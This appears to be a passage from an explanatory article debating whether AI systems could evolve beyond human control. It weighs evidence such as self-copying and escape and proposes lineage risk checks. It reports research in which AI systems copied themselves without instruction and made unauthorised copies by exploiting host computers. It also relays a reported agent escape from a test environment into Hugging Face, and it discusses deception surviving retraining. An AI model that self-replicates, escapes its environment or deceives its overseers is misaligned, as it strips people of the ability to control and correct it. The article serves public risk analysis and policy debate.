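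Rainey does not find the prospect comforting, because governments or religious groups could manipulate what parents pass on. The process would also be slow for AI. At 25 years per human generation, 35 rounds would take almost 900 years, and a single software update could overwrite the inherited information. Rainey and Michael Hochberg return to the idea in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025). According to a press release from the science news service idw, the outcome will depend less on technology than on how societies, governments and institutions shape the relationship.

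### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Some of these disagreements are about words, such as whether breeding counts as natural selection. Others are about how cautious to be when the evidence is uncertain. Müller and colleagues want governments to act before the evidence is conclusive, because the harm could be irreversible. Boudry replies that excessive caution about nuclear power and genetically modified crops has itself caused deaths, though he accepts a stronger case for caution when the possible harm is catastrophic. Several other disagreements are about facts that researchers could investigate.

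| Question | Evidence that AI remains domesticated | Evidence of a shift towards wild selection |
|---|---|---|
| Do AIs reproduce without human control? | Copies last only where people choose to run them | Copies persist in the open and pass on changes |
| Does greater ability weaken control? | More capable models are just as easy to correct and switch off | The same safeguards fail more often as ability rises |
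| Does retraining remove deception? | Tests that played no part in retraining find less of it | Such tests find as much as before, or more |
| Do independent users favour the same traits? | Altered models diverge according to their users' aims | Separate lineages converge on evading control |

*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes five checks of whether an AI system can "become a lineage". Inspectors would ask whether it can create copies or new instances by itself, whether its memories, instructions or code persist, whether these can change, whether some versions do better than others, and whether it can act on outside systems. Developers would also keep records of each version's ancestry, which would help researchers tell inherited changes from independent ones.

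Researchers have already observed part of this process. According to The Brighter Side of News, the April paper said that known agents could not fully replicate themselves. In July, Müller and colleagues cited research in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and other research in which they made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in host computers. Readers of Boudry's second essay said that an agent running on OpenAI models had recently escaped its test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face.

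An AI can copy itself or escape once without evolving. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that the self-copying they cite is not yet a result of evolution, and neither side reports a population of AIs that keeps reproducing outside human control and accumulates inherited changes. This supports Boudry's description of the present, but the self-copying results also support his opponents' claim that AIs are acquiring some of the abilities they would need to go feral.

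### Whether unpredictability is reassuring

If evolution often depends on accidents of history, it is harder to believe either that AI must replace people or that AIs will always stay tame, because both claims require almost every possible history to end the same way. In the clean-up example, the self-copying program disappears if it has no resistant variants and recovers if it has 100 among a million, and whether it has them may be a matter of chance.

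A tame ancestry might help, because AIs that went feral might keep some of the traits that developers had selected. One reader of Boudry's first essay noted that feral dogs, which descend from animals that people bred, still tend to be friendlier than wolves. But nobody knows how long the AIs' traits would last. Reversed selection soon erased most effects of the fruit flies' past, whereas the history of Lenski's bacteria continued to affect their evolution.

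Even if each AI lineage is likely to stay tame, there may be so many lineages that at least one goes feral, just as sabre teeth could be unlikely to evolve in any given lineage but likely to evolve somewhere. This does not make replacement likely, because a feral AI would still have to survive, spread and overcome human defences. Boudry himself thinks that some AIs will probably go feral eventually.

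These probabilities also depend on what people do. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2025), in *Engineering and Responsibility*, dislikes biological metaphors for AI because people are responsible for the systems they engineer but not for true evolution. Müller and colleagues want AI reproduction to stay under central human control. Boudry is less worried about the present but also supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents.
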